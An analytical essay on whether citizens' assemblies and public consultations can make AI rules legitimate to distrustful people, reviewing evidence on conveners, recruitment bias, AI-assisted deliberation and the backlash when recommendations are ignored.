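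China is particularly difficult to include because organisers could hardly recruit a cross-section of its people without the government's permission, and many of those people would be careful about what they said in front of others. The Chinese government also claims Taiwan as its territory, so it is unlikely to regard a process promoted by a Taiwanese ambassador as neutral. A different organiser could avoid that objection but would still have difficulty recruiting participants.

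Abiri writes that a single global settlement rarely wins recognition across different political communities, and he favours national or municipal rules with local variations. A Nigerian might see an assembly of strangers from a hundred countries as fairer than Meta, or as just as remote. Nobody has tested this. A scenario experiment could do so quite cheaply by attributing the same AI rule to a company, a national government, the UN or an independent assembly.

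### Taiwan's evidence

Tang's case for participation rests largely on Taiwan, where scammers were using AI to impersonate Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, in advertisements. According to Tang's website, the organisers sent 200,000 text messages to random phone numbers and then chose 447 people by lottery from the thousands who volunteered. Those chosen discussed the problem in 44 online rooms, and 85% agreed on measures that included making platforms liable for losses from unsolicited deepfakes. Tang told the AI Now Institute, which researches the social effects of AI, that the government published legal drafts two months after the assembly and that all of them passed within another two months.

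This is a far stronger response than any AI company has given to its own forums. The outcome is less certain. Tang said in the interview that there are "no deepfake ads anymore" on Taiwanese social media, while the website reports a 94% fall in impersonation advertisements. Either would be a great success, but platforms' fear of liability could have produced it even without the public's help in writing the law.

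Rose goes further and uses Taiwan as evidence that participation rebuilds trust. He repeats Tang's claim that digital tools, along with changes in values and communication, helped raise trust in the government from 9% in 2014 to 70% in 2020. But the two figures are for different governments. In 2014 protesters occupied the legislature to oppose a trade agreement with China, and in 2016 voters replaced the governing party. By 2020 Taiwan was also handling the Covid-19 pandemic unusually well, and Tang's own website credits tools such as a live map of mask supplies. Participation may have contributed to the rise in trust, but the two figures can't show how much.

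Taiwan is not an example of an independent convener either. Tang favours what she calls the plural sector, meaning cooperatives, charities and other bodies that are neither part of the state nor run purely for profit, but the deepfake assembly took place while she was digital minister. The law followed because the government and legislature wanted to act. If the assembly did win over sceptical Taiwanese people, the speed of the response is as good an explanation as the identity of the organiser.

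### Who would pay, and who would have to listen?

An independent body has to find funding and an audience, which can be hard. The Citizens' Track on AI, for example, campaigns to bring community assemblies and global deliberation into international AI governance. About thirty organisations support it, including the Ada Lovelace Institute in London and Ugandan Women in AI, but in September 2026 it was still holding workshops to design a toolkit for community assemblies.

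*A Citizens Track on AI Governance* (Davies, Field Reid and colleagues, 2026), the campaign's white paper, calls for investment in community assemblies and in the institutions that would link them to global decisions. According to a summary from the Social Science Research Council, an American research organisation, it also calls on leaders to create "docking points", where officials would hear and consider what assemblies recommend. These are currently requests that funders and officials can decline.

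States are likely to be among those funders and partners. The campaign's interim secretariat is Connected by Data, a British group that works to give communities a say over data and AI. Connected by Data's *How can the voices of affected communities be placed more central* (2026) describes an early planning workshop that the group held with Switzerland's foreign ministry. A suspicious observer in another country could point to that government's involvement, even though the partnership is not improper and Switzerland is a particularly uncontroversial partner.

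Money from AI companies would look worse. A foundation or a pool of several governments would look better, particularly if they paid the whole sum in advance and could not withdraw it once they saw where the discussion was going. Members could also choose their own expert witnesses. Accepting these two measures would be a much bigger sacrifice for a manipulative funder than for an honest one, so a funder's willingness to accept them would be evidence of honesty.

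A harder problem is that the campaign is aimed at the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which can't bind companies such as OpenAI or governments such as China's. The Dialogue brings together all member states, companies and civil society. Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance* describes it as a discussion forum whose outputs are co-chairs' summaries and contributions to other UN processes. Connected by Data's *Consultation Response on UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) asks for affected communities to help monitor any commitments governments make, but agreeing to this would not give the forum binding power.

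| Process | Who convenes it | Who has to respond |
|---|---|---|
| Landemore's first stage | AI companies | Nobody |
| Landemore's final stage | United Nations | Governments, if they commit to it |
| Citizens' Track on AI | Civil society groups | Nobody yet; it seeks "docking points" |
| Taiwan's deepfake assembly | Government | No stated duty, but legislators acted within months |
| Snohomish County assembly | Nonprofit | County council, by prior agreement |

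People with the power to act on advice tend not to have the public's trust, and vice versa. Snohomish County's arrangement is a modest way round this problem because it separates the organiser from the body that has to reply. A government or company could do the same for AI rules without waiting for the UN, but it would still have to find an organiser that distrustful people believed was independent.

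### When AI runs the discussion

Landemore's first two stages would also put AI systems in charge of much of the work, which gives people something else to distrust. She recognises some of the risks, citing an investigation by *The Economist* that compared 25 leading models with respondents to a survey of values in 88 countries. The models were often more extreme than the average person, and some were more secular or individualist than any society in the survey. Models with those values could skew a summary of what humanity wants.

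In *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) surveyed 1,850 German adults in February 2025 about the use of humans or AI for tasks in public deliberation, such as summarising arguments, checking facts and spotting disruptive behaviour. Each person read descriptions of six tasks drawn at random from a list of twelve, with three randomly attributed to humans and three to AI. After each description, respondents rated their interest in taking part and the quality of discussion they expected. The quality score combined five answers, including whether they trusted the process and thought it would be fair.

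Attributing a task to AI had small effects, lowering willingness to take part by 0.30 points (about 0.15 standard deviations) and expected quality by 0.29 points (about 0.22 standard deviations). But people were especially wary of having AI summarise, organise and combine arguments, the tasks for which AI is most needed in Landemore's plan. They minded AI fact-checkers much less.

Willingness also fell much more for some people than for others. The published estimates put the fall at about 0.47 for people one standard deviation more worried than average about AI's risks, and 0.13 for people one standard deviation less worried. People who saw many benefits in AI showed little or no reluctance. General attitudes to technology made no difference. A consultation on AI rules that uses AI to run the discussion could therefore lose some of the people with the strongest objections to AI, and so understate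 public concern about it.

Respondents reacted to a description and might have changed their minds after trying what it described. Participants in other experiments have sometimes preferred AI-assisted results to human ones, but Jungherr and Rauchfleisch point out that those participants were paid or required to take part, whereas people can ignore a public consultation. The results come from one country, and attitudes to AI may have shifted since early 2025. The researchers also didn't tell respondents who ran the AI. Germans might object less to a system run by a university than to one run by the company whose rules were under discussion, and a convener could test this by varying the name on the invitation.

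## Who is chosen, and whether outsiders feel represented

An organiser that distrustful people can accept must also find members they can accept. Very few of the people affected by a rule take part, so the members have to represent the rest. Organisers usually argue that they do, based on two claims that are weaker than they sound: that the members were chosen by lottery and that they resemble the population.

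### Lotteries, quotas and refusals

Most citizens' assemblies choose their members in two steps. The organiser first invites thousands of people at random, then draws members from those who accept, using quotas so that the group matches the population on a few traits such as age, gender, region and education. The first step gives everyone a similar chance of an invitation, and the second corrects some of the differences between people who accept and people who refuse.

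Most people invited to take part in citizens' forums decline. According to Germann's *Mini-Publics, (Lack of) Representativeness, and Legitimacy Beliefs* (2025), only 3% of those invited to the G1000, a Belgian citizens' summit, agreed to come. The rate was 7% for an assembly on electoral reform in British Columbia and 8% for the Dutch Civic Forum, where almost half of those selected then did not attend.

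Even if nobody refused an invitation, small groups would often be unrepresentative by chance. Spada and Peixoto (2025) report in *The Limits of Representativeness in Citizens’ Assemblies* that the median mini-public in an OECD database has 40 members. If 60% of a population favours a policy, the share in favour among 40 people drawn at random will usually be between 45% and 75%, and about one such group in eight will start without a majority in favour.

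Increasing the group from 40 members to 1,000 would solve that problem by cutting the margin of error from 15 points to 3. But the larger group will be just as lopsided if the people who refuse to join differ from those who accept.

### How distrust skews the membership

Suppose half of a population trusts the government and half does not, and the government invites 10,000 people to an assembly on AI. If 6% of the trusting invitees and 2% of the distrusting ones accept, there will be 300 trusting volunteers and 100 distrusting ones, so three quarters of the volunteers will trust the government.

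Quotas for education need not correct this, even if education and trust are related. Suppose that half of the people invited are graduates, and that 60% of graduates trust the government, compared with 40% of everyone else:

| | Invited | Trusting volunteers | Distrusting volunteers | Share of volunteers who trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduates | 5,000 | 180 | 40 | 82% |
| Non-graduates | 5,000 | 120 | 60 | 67% |
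| Everyone | 10,000 | 300 | 100 | 75% |

Graduates make up 55% of the volunteers. If an organiser fully corrects this imbalance by filling 40 seats with 20 graduates and 20 non-graduates, the assembly will still have 29.7 trusting members on average, compared with 30 without a quota.

In a low-trust society, the same acceptance rates would make the assembly even less representative of the country. If only 20% of people trusted the government, they would make up 43% of the volunteers.

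These numbers are invented, but something similar seems to have happened in Luxembourg, where the government convened a climate assembly in 2022. In surveys, 80% of the assembly's members were satisfied with the government, compared with 60% of the public. If those figures are right, satisfied people were about 2.7 times as likely as everyone else to end up in the assembly. Some members may have become more satisfied with the government after it invited them, which would make the true ratio smaller.

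The obvious remedy is a quota based on trust. An organiser could ask about trust on the reply card, and in the example would have 100 distrusting volunteers for 20 seats. Germann recommends a similar quota based on people's views of the policy under discussion, which organisers rarely use. A trust quota would help, but the distrusting people who volunteer probably aren't typical of those who throw the letter away. People who distrust the government may also be unwilling to say so on a government form.

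### Whether a better letter helps

Organisers could also try to persuade more of the reluctant people to come. Bechtold, Gangl and colleagues, in *Representative Personalities?*, tested this in Austria, where the federal government held nine one-day assemblies in autumn 2023 on lessons from the Covid-19 pandemic. The national statistics office sent each of 14,999 people one of three invitation letters, assigned at random. The standard letter asked for ideas and solutions, and the second asked for personal experiences. The third stressed that the assembly needed different points of view, including those of people rarely heard.

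This third letter drew about 17% more acceptances than the standard one. That gain is uncertain because it depends on giving more weight to the larger provinces, especially Vienna, where the letter did best. An appendix table with no mention of such weighting shows an effect less than half as large, too small to distinguish from zero.

Bechtold and colleagues also report that the letter appealed mainly to better-educated people and put others off. That result looks unreliable. Better-educated Austrians had more than twice the odds of accepting whichever letter they received, and the published model appears to have no separate term for education, so its estimate of the letter's effect may include this general difference.

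Their comparison of members with the general population is more useful. On a five-point scale of how far people feel in control of their own lives, members averaged 3.95 and the public 3.50. Members recruited by the third letter scored 0.13 lower than those who received the standard one, which narrowed the gap but didn't close it. Someone who thinks nothing they do makes any difference has little reason to spend a Saturday advising the government, though a sense of control is not the same as political trust. Bechtold and colleagues also asked about trust in institutions but don't report whether members were more trusting than the public.

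### What outsiders make of a skewed assembly

Lisbon's citizens' assembly chose its members by lottery, without quotas. *Who Participates in Deliberative Democracy (and Does it Matter)?* reports that they were more educated and more likely to have white-collar jobs than the city's population as a whole. In this respect they resembled elected officials, which could make the assembly less appealing to people who distrust politicians if they like assemblies because the members are not politicians. The Lisbon researchers predicted that people would have less faith in an assembly made up mostly of the well-off.

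Germann tested a closely related idea on 1,308 Irish adults in late 2022, reusing the basic-income plan from the earlier Irish experiment. In every version, Parliament made the final decision, which again went against what the respondent wanted. Parliament decided alone in one version. In the others, an assembly first recommended the same outcome, and respondents read exact figures on how closely the assembly matched the Irish population.

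| How the assembly compared with the population | Change in perceived fairness | Change in acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Matched it closely | +0.17 | +0.17 |
| 5 points too many graduates | +0.09 | +0.05 |
| 5 points too many people who disagreed with the respondent | +0.08 | +0.08 |
| 20 points too many graduates | +0.07 | +0.05 |
| 20 points too many people who disagreed with the respondent | −0.01 | −0.01 |

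The changes are relative to parliament deciding alone, apparently on a scale from 0 to 1. A gain of 0.17 is large, at about 0.6 standard deviations. A 5-point bias cut the gain by half or more, and a 20-point bias in opinions eliminated it. Graduates disliked an excess of graduates as much as other people did, so respondents were not simply favoring their own group.

In an assembly of 40, a 5-point bias means one side has only two more members than its share of the public would give it. If the public is evenly split on a question, nearly two thirds of fair lotteries will favour one side by at least that much. If people reacted this way to real assemblies, hardly any assembly of normal size would keep the full gain.

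There are reasons to think they wouldn't. Respondents read precise figures about the assembly's bias but none about parliament's, although parliament isn't representative of Ireland either. In real life, almost nobody sees such figures. Germann notes that the Irish assembly of 2016–18, which discussed abortion, had too many middle-class and highly educated members, and that the Irish media barely discussed this imbalance.

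The Luxembourg researchers surveyed about 2,250 residents while the climate assembly was still meeting. They told randomly chosen groups one true fact about the assembly's members, then asked how likely they were to accept recommendations from an assembly like it. Some learned that people with little education were under-represented (36% of members against 46% of the population), and others that satisfied voters or environmentalists were over-represented. One group learned that the share of Luxembourg nationals exactly matched the population.

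None of these facts changed average acceptance by a detectable amount. Differences appeared when the researchers separated people who had already said they would accept such an assembly's conclusions from those who had not. Three of the five facts about bias made the supporters less accepting. The doubters did not react to the facts about bias, which may only have confirmed what they thought, but the accurate share of nationals raised their acceptance from 5.9 to 6.4 out of 10. This is encouraging for a convener facing distrust, but the pattern needs to be replicated. Testing six facts in two groups gave twelve chances to find an effect, and none of the four effects found had a p-value far below the usual threshold for statistical significance.

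An experiment in Finland found that a general assurance of representativeness has even less effect. Himmelroos, Jäske and Setälä (2025), in *Public trust in advisory mini-publics*, asked 2,992 Finns about a real citizens' jury that had advised the environment ministry on climate policy in 2021. Some respondents read only that the jury had 33 members, while others also read that the members represented the whole population as well as possible in age, gender, education and place of residence. The added description made people slightly more likely to think that the jury could represent diverse views and would influence politicians, but it did not raise their overall trust in the jury. Learning that university researchers had organised the jury did not raise trust either, even though 80% of Finns trust universities.

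Reading one of the jury's recommendations with its reasons did raise trust, by about a third of a point out of 10. The recommendation was to make climate-friendly food cheaper without artificially raising other prices. Few people would feel they had lost out from that, so the result doesn't show that giving reasons gets people to accept a rule they dislike.

Germann's respondents may have cared so much more about membership than the Finns and Luxembourgers did because they had all just read that a decision went against them, and a biased assembly gave them grounds to reject it. In Luxembourg, there was no recommendation yet to object to. If this explanation is right, people will mostly ignore who sat on a panel about AI until it recommends something they hate.

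### "People like me"

Whether outsiders see the members as people like themselves may matter more than whether the members statistically resemble the population. *How minipublics can help democracy* (van Dijk, Pow and Marien) describes a survey about a mini-public in Northern Ireland, which discussed whether the region should stay in the United Kingdom or join a united Ireland. Respondents were much more likely to see its members as people like themselves than to see politicians that way. Respondents who saw the members that way were also more supportive of mini-publics. This is a correlation, and people may feel closer to the members because they already like the idea of an assembly.

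Respondents cared most about the trait most relevant to the question. Unionists thought it especially important to include unionists, and nationalists to include nationalists, but each side also wanted the other included. For a panel on AI rules, the equivalent trait might be whether someone's job is at risk or whether they trust the company that will apply the rules, but organisers seldom report either.

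People who are hostile to elites may care more about whether an assembly's members resemble them. Himmelroos and colleagues cite an older study of the British Columbia assembly, in which people with populist attitudes trusted the assembly more if they thought people like them were in it. Other people were more inclined to follow its advice if they thought the members had become experts. Advertising how much the members learned may therefore mainly reassure people without populist attitudes, who needed reassurance least.

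### Lafont's objection

The philosopher Cristina Lafont thinks that resembling an assembly's members is a bad reason to follow its decisions. In *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts* (Lafont, 2020), she calls it "blind deference" when people go along with someone's decisions without any reason to expect that they would have made the same ones if they had the relevant information. She does not object to delegation. Someone who votes as their trade union suggests may know very little about the issue, but they have grounds to think that the union shares their aims.

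Lafont argues that an assembly chosen by lot gives outsiders no such grounds. Unless its members are unanimous, some share a given outsider's values and some don't, and the outsider can't tell which of them ended up in the majority. Outsiders also didn't choose the members and can't vote them out. Lafont thinks the resemblance that the Northern Irish respondents felt doesn't help, because being an ordinary person is too vague a likeness to predict how anyone will decide. She also insists that surveys can't settle whether deference is legitimate, since that depends on the quality of the arguments.

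Robert Goodin, another political theorist, replied with an argument from probability. Under certain conditions, majority rule gets each person their way more often than any other decision procedure, so people who defer to a majority for that reason are not deferring blindly. Lafont accepts this. Applied to an assembly, the argument would be that if 70% of a truly representative group backs a rule after studying it, a randomly chosen outsider has roughly a 70% chance of backing it after the same study.

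This works for an average outsider, but a distrustful one knows she isn't average, and refusals make her position worse. Suppose that after discussion 70% of trusting people would back a rule letting companies test their own AI systems, but only 20% of distrusting people would. In the evenly split population described earlier, a representative assembly would reject the rule, with 45% in favour. If refusals left the assembly three quarters trusting, it would adopt the rule, with 57.5% in favour. A distrusting outsider who followed that assembly's advice would have a one in five chance of agreeing with it on reflection. She wouldn't be deferring blindly, because she would have good reason to expect an answer she would reject.

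Others think Lafont asks too much of citizens. Warren and Gastil (2015) argue that in large and complex democracies people must trust others to judge most issues for them, so institutions should help them trust wisely. James Fishkin of the Stanford lab replies that a mini-public is meant to show what the public would think if it were better informed, not to mirror raw opinion. That is a fair defence of the method, but it does little to reassure someone who suspects that the organiser chose the information.

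André Bächtiger and Saskia Goldberg propose a compromise: people may rely on an assembly when it confirms what they already think, but should look into its reasons when it contradicts them or decides by only a narrow majority. Lafont finds this entirely plausible, and it is close to her own view. She wants assemblies to provoke public debate and objects to using them as a substitute for it.

In *Just Advisory and Maximally Representative*, Goldberg (2021) tested whether non-participants share Lafont's doubts. In 2019 she asked 167 students at the University of Stuttgart to compare and rate imaginary forums on a home for asylum seekers or on higher waste charges. The forums' features varied at random. Students most liked forums that advised elected politicians, who then made the final decision, and least liked forums that made binding decisions. They wanted large groups, and random selection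 raised a forum's rating by 0.47 points on a seven-point scale compared with letting people volunteer. They also preferred in-person meetings to online ones.

Some of the students first read arguments for and against various designs, including Lafont's critique. They rated forums more highly overall, but their preference for advisory over binding forums also grew. So knowing the objection did not turn them against assemblies, provided that someone else made the final decision. Goldberg admits that they may have been wary of an unfamiliar institution rather than sharing Lafont's reasoning. Her students are also a small and unusual sample, though larger surveys in the United States, Ireland and Finland found the same preference for advisory over binding power.

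Company panels on AI rules are advisory, so they avoid the most serious form of Lafont's objection. But the students wanted elected politicians to make the final decision, and with company panels, the company's staff make it. Someone who distrusts the company therefore has no reason to follow the panel and can't remove the people who decide.

### Who is missing from an online AI panel

Online panels on AI also exclude people before they have the chance to refuse, because joining requires an internet connection and the ability to read a language the organiser uses. OpenAI's survey on its Model Spec, for example, took only people who read English. In a country such as Chile or Mexico, those people are probably better educated and better off than most of their compatriots, much like the members in Lisbon, and the gap is likely to be well over 5 points.

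Weighting can't correct for a panel that leaves out people who are offline. If a panel has too few older people, an analyst can count each of them twice, but people who were left out have no answers to count. The analyst can only assume that an offline farmer thinks like an online person of the same age and gender. That assumption is risky for AI, because using the technology may shape what people think of it.

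The people left out still have a stake in the rules, because an algorithm can reject someone's job application even if they have never used a chatbot.

Organisers can fix some of these problems at low cost. They can send invitations by post or deliver them by hand, as in Snohomish County, lend people devices, pay for their time and run groups in local languages with human interpreters. Spada and Peixoto suggest that organisers stop claiming to represent everyone and use mini-publics to include particular groups that existing institutions leave out. A company could follow this advice by convening a panel of, for example, workers whose employers use AI to monitor them, and describing it as such.

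A company that wants to claim it has consulted a cross-section of the public should publish what share of the people it invited took part, and how much the participants trusted the company when they joined. It could then compare their trust with that of a random sample that an independent pollster surveys by post or in person. If 70% of the panel trusted the company and 30% of the public did, readers could take that difference into account when interpreting the results.

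## What happens when recommendations are not followed

A panel can match the public closely and still change nothing, because almost all mini-publics only give advice. The convener may adopt some recommendations, rewrite others and drop the rest. *Can the use of minipublics backfire?* (Van Dijk and Lefevere, 2022) cites two studies of how often authorities carry out recommendations. In an OECD review of 55 mini-publics, authorities carried out all the recommendations in about 40% of cases, some in about 50% and none in about 10%. In a study of 39 participatory processes in Spain, they carried out all the recommendations in only about 10% of cases and some in about 80%.

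People who hear that a government ignored its own assembly's recommendations might not care, since without an assembly the government would have decided alone. But they might also think worse of the government than if it had never held one.

### Why being asked can make people angrier

When people are consulted about a decision and it still goes against them, they can be more disappointed than if nobody had asked, which psychologists call the frustration effect. People who aren't consulted have little reason to expect a decision to reflect their views, but an invitation to take part raises their expectations. They may also conclude that the convener never meant to listen, or that it listened and didn't care, and they take either as disrespect.

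John Hibbing and Elizabeth Theiss-Morse showed the effect with a money game, which Van Dijk and Lefevere describe. A decision-maker divided $20 between himself and a participant, and always kept $17. Participants thought he had been given the role by chance, but he was working with the researchers. Participants who had spoken to him before he decided rated him as less fair and were less satisfied with their $3 than those who had no chance to speak. Hibbing and Theiss-Morse concluded that having a voice in such a situation is "not just neutral, it is deleterious".

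The decision-maker's greed probably matters here. A man who keeps $17 after hearing you out has considered your case and dismissed it, whereas one who never heard from you may not have thought about it. In the game used in *How Voice Shapes Reactions to Impartial Decision-makers* (Kleine, Langenbach and Zhurakhovska, 2017), the decision-maker divided money between two other people and had none of her own at stake. People who could first tell her what they thought was fair treated her more kindly afterwards, whatever she had decided.

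Real disputes with a neutral judge fit this second result. In the 1980s, New Jersey sent small car-accident claims to arbitration. *Voice, Control, and Belonging* (MacCoun, 2005) reports that the people involved rated telling their side as more important than winning. People seem to tolerate losing after being heard when the person who decides gains nothing from their loss. A company that sets rules for its own chatbot often does gain, so it has less reason to expect that tolerance.

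### The Belgian experiment

In the money game, people reacted to someone who had ignored them personally. Van Dijk and Lefevere tested whether people who only read about a mini-public react in the same way. They surveyed 3,102 members of an online panel in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking region of Belgium, in June and July 2020. Respondents ranked eight transport measures, such as bicycle lanes and railway investment, from most to least preferred. They then read an invented newspaper report on how the Flemish government had decided to spend an extra €10 million on transport. Each person saw one of five versions, assigned at random:

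1. The government asked 50 randomly selected citizens for advice and adopted both measures they recommended.
2. It asked them, adopted one of the two measures and chose the other itself.
3. It asked them, adopted neither measure and chose two different ones.
4. It discussed the matter internally and decided, with no mini-public.
5. It consulted experts and interest groups and decided, with no mini-public.

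The software picked the measures at random, so people in every group were equally likely to get what they wanted. Differences between the groups therefore came from the process, not the policy. Respondents answered on seven-point scales, and the table compares their answers with those of people who read that the government had decided internally.

| Measure | Both recommendations adopted | Neither adopted |
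|---|---|---|
| Perceived fairness | +0.64 | −0.64 |
| Decision acceptance | +0.45 | −0.53 |
| Trust in the government on transport | +0.20 | −0.26 |
| General trust in the government | No significant effect | −0.24 |

The last row shows that ignoring the panel's advice on one transport budget lowered general trust in the government, while following it did not detectably raise that trust. This result should worry a distrusted government most.

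Adopting only one of two recommendations also seemed to lower the scores, by 0.15 to 0.32 points depending on the measure. Van Dijk and Lefevere made no prediction about this case, so the result is more tentative than the others. The comparison with a government that had consulted experts and interest groups gave similar results, except that the gain in trust on transport was no longer statistically significant.

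Acceptance matters most among people who dislike a decision, but adopting all of the panel's recommendations did not detectably raise acceptance among those who got the measures they liked least. Ignoring the panel seems to have lowered acceptance more the less people liked the measures the government chose. This second pattern comes from an exploratory analysis, and both patterns depend on fairly small groups at the ends of the scale. If both patterns hold up, then among the people a consultation most needs to win over, following the recommendations raises acceptance less than the averages suggest, and ignoring them lowers it more.

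The respondents were volunteers, and men, older people, graduates and people interested in politics were overrepresented. The experiment also covered only one issue, and Flemish parties broadly agree that it needs action. A refusal on a more divisive subject could provoke a stronger reaction, or people might care so much about the outcome that they barely notice the process.

### The odds a convener needs

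The Belgian figures allow a rough estimate of when a convener should expect to gain from asking. Suppose that it will adopt all of a panel's advice with probability p and otherwise none of it. If full adoption raises a score by G and refusal lowers it by L, the expected change is pG − (1 − p)L. This is zero when p = L / (G + L), which gives the following break-even chances:

- Perceived fairness: 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.64) = 50%
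- Decision acceptance: 0.53 / (0.45 + 0.53) = 54%
- Trust in the government on transport: 0.26 / (0.20 + 0.26) = 57%

Following recommendations produces no measurable gain in general trust to offset the loss from not following them. On these figures, a convener could avoid an expected net loss of trust only if it were certain to adopt every recommendation.

All-or-nothing adoption is unusual, however. The OECD's record shows full adoption in 40% of cases, partial adoption in 50% and refusal in 10%. At those rates, the full adoptions and refusals would together raise acceptance by 0.13 points on average (0.4 × 0.45 − 0.1 × 0.53), but the partial adoptions would lower that average to between +0.05 and −0.03, or roughly zero. With the Spanish record, acceptance would fall by an average of between 0.13 and 0.26 points.

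I would not put much weight on the decimals.

In the experiment, partial adoption meant adopting exactly half of the recommendations. A government that adopts nine out of ten would presumably gain more acceptance than one that adopts only one. The two counts also include only the recommendations that authorities carried out, which can be fewer than they first agreed to. Still, the calculation shows that an ordinary record of following advice may be too poor to raise acceptance at all.

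### Why the Irish respondents were more forgiving

Germann and colleagues found no such damage in Ireland, where people still saw the process as slightly fairer when an assembly's recommendations were ignored than when there was no assembly. The two experiments used scales of different lengths, so the table gives each effect as a percentage of the scale's full range.

| Effect compared with no mini-public | Belgium | Ireland |
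|---|---|---|
| Fairness, advice followed | +10.7 | +9.6 |
| Fairness, advice ignored | −10.7 | +4.5 |
| Acceptance, advice followed | +7.5 | +5.8 |
| Acceptance, advice ignored | −8.8 | +1.4 (not significant) |

The experiments nearly agree about advice that the authorities follow but disagree about advice they ignore. Differences between the control groups may partly explain this. The Irish researchers told all participants at the start that the decision could go to a citizens' assembly first, and the control group then read that no assembly had met. That group knew the authorities had passed up a chance to consult the public and may have rated the process lower for it, so even an ignored assembly could look good by comparison. The Belgian control groups, by contrast, read nothing about mini-publics.

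A gloomier control group can't be the whole explanation, because it would raise both Irish effects by the same amount and leave the gap between them unchanged. The gap in fairness between followed and ignored advice is about 21 points in Belgium and only 5 in Ireland, so Irish respondents must also have minded the refusal itself less than Belgian respondents did.

The kind of decision could explain this. The Irish plan was a yes-or-no question that the media had debated widely, so readers could easily imagine that the other side had won the argument. The Flemish government asked citizens how to spend a sum of money and then spent it on something else without giving a reason. Irish people have also seen their governments fail to act on some recommendations from real assemblies, such as fixed parliamentary terms. If frustration comes from disappointed expectations, people who already know that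 a government may not follow an assembly's advice should feel less frustrated.

Germann and colleagues expected people to be more forgiving if voters overruled the assembly in a referendum than if parliament did, but they found no clear difference. They also warn that backlash could build up if authorities ignored one assembly after another, which researchers can't test with a single story.

### The French Climate Convention

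In France, President Emmanuel Macron convened the Citizens' Convention for Climate, a group of 150 people chosen by lot, and promised to pass on its proposals "without filter". According to a count cited by Germann and colleagues, the government rejected 53% of the proposals and watered down or otherwise modified another 37%, leaving about one in ten intact.

The promise probably made the outcome worse for the government, because it led people to reasonably expect that the advice would become law. The Belgian results suggest that a record like this would lower both perceived fairness and trust, but the comparison is loose because neither experiment included a modified recommendation. People might see a watered-down proposal as a sensible compromise or as a broken promise. The counts don't measure which reaction was more common among the French public, and a change in Macron's popularity would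 be poor evidence because voters judged him on many things besides the Convention.

In *Trust Issues*, Settles reports interviews, carried out between December 2025 and March 2026, with 25 people who had taken part in German assemblies. The follow-up disappointed them most consistently. When politicians dismissed their work without giving reasons, they experienced it as disrespect rather than an ordinary policy outcome. One participant said that officials had accepted the results gratefully and then done nothing, and concluded that "it was always just for show". When there was silence at the end, people also saw the earlier stages differently, including ones they had enjoyed.

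The interviewees had given up their time to participate and had more reason to feel slighted than someone reading about the outcome in the news. With 25 interviews and no comparison group, Settles can show how disappointment arises but not how often.

### Whether giving reasons helps

Settles concludes from a small set of interviews that when authorities reject a recommendation, trust can survive only if they explain why. That is a strong claim for so few interviews, but Swedish experiments support the milder claim that explanations help.

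*Det är inte över förrän det är över* ("It's not over until it's over"; De Fine Licht, Agerberg and Esaiasson, 2023) summarises two experiments, with 2,911 and 3,704 participants. Everyone read that a municipality had decided to close a fictional school. In the second experiment, participants imagined that their own children went there. The researchers varied whether officials had talked with parents before deciding, and what the officials did afterwards. In some versions, officials announced the closure directly to the families, explained its benefits (such as better teaching) or let parents help decide how to carry it out.

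All three steps made the imagined parents more positive, whether or not officials had talked with parents beforehand. The explanation therefore helped even when officials had heard the parents' views and closed the school anyway. This is close to ignoring advice, except that no group of citizens had agreed on a recommendation for officials to reject. Goovaerts, De Fine Licht and Marien argue in *Decision Acceptance in Times of Participatory Political Decision-Making* that giving reasons should also reduce the negative reaction when officials do reject a recommendation, because the reasons show that politicians considered it.

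An earlier experiment had less encouraging results. In *Responsiveness Beyond Policy Satisfaction*, Esaiasson, Gilljam and Persson (2016) asked 975 Swedish adults about a plan to liberalise immigration law. Some read that politicians had followed the public debate closely before deciding, some that politicians had also explained their views, and others that there had been little debate. The table shows the effects on scales from 0 to 10.

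| Outcome | Politicians listened | Politicians listened and explained | Respondent got the preferred decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willingness to comply | +1.2 | +1.0 | +3.1 |
| Trust in the politicians | +1.2 | +1.3 | +3.3 |
| Satisfaction with the decision | +0.6 | +0.3 (not significant) | +5.2 |

In the immigration story, politicians who listened and also explained themselves did almost no better than those who only listened. But respondents read only that the politicians had explained themselves, not the explanation itself. In the school experiments, respondents read actual reasons, which may be why explaining helped there. A company that announces it has "carefully considered" all the feedback is doing roughly what the politicians in the immigration story did.

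Esaiasson and colleagues also followed a real dispute in a Swedish suburb, where the council planned to reorganise schools attended by nearly 700 children. Parents protested, and the council compromised by sparing some schools. Of 214 protesters surveyed before and after the decision, 95% disliked the original plan and 53% disliked the final one. Those satisfied with the outcome became happier with local democracy, while the rest did not change noticeably. Partial adoption did no visible harm here, unlike in Belgium. But the parents had forced the council to listen and had not been invited to help write the plan, so they may have expected less.

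### What AI companies risk by asking

AI companies seldom say in advance what they will do with the public's advice. After its survey on the Model Spec, OpenAI adopted some changes, deferred some and refused others. This resembles partial adoption, the case in which scores fell slightly in the Belgian experiment. Meta has not named a change that resulted from its forums, which to an outsider is close to no response at all. Germann and colleagues point out that neither their experiment nor the Belgian one tested what happens when an institution gives no response.

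Calling the process advisory is unlikely to protect a company from blame if it rejects the recommendations. The Belgian newspaper report stated that the government had no obligation to adopt them, but readers still held the refusal against the government. They may have felt that anyone who gathers 50 people has implicitly agreed to listen to them.

When a convener rejects an assembly's recommendations, distrustful people may not be surprised, but the convener loses the one group that the assembly could have won over. Expectations of governments are already low. In the OECD's *Political voice, barriers to participation and implications for trust in government* (2026), 40% of people say elected officials do not care what people like them want. Even so, in Ireland it was distrustful people who cared whether the authorities followed the assembly's advice. *Trust in Decision-Making Authorities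 Dictates the Form of the Interactive Relationship* gives some support to a distrusted company's hope that people who expect nothing can't be disappointed. It found that employees who trusted management reacted especially badly to an unfair process with a poor outcome.

The break-even calculation also gives a company an incentive to ask only about changes it already wants to make, since it can then follow all the advice it receives. Its table of adopted recommendations would look good, but suspicious readers who asked who chose the questions would recognize the tactic. A more honest company would ask the panel a difficult question, such as whether a chatbot may produce erotica, and say beforehand which answers it could not accept and why. People would then know what they could influence before they committed their time.

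The company could also promise to answer every recommendation by a fixed date. Snohomish County's council agreed in advance to respond to its assembly. The Dutch government had six months to assess the advice of a 175-member climate assembly, according to EP Groningen's *Values rise to the top in Dutch national climate citizens assembly*. A change of leadership can put such a promise at risk. In the Dutch case, a caretaker government received the recommendations in December 2025, and the job of judging them fell to ministers who had not yet taken office. An AI company can change its leadership or product plans just as quickly, so it should publish the promise, name the person responsible for the reply and give an outside body the right to report whether the company replied.

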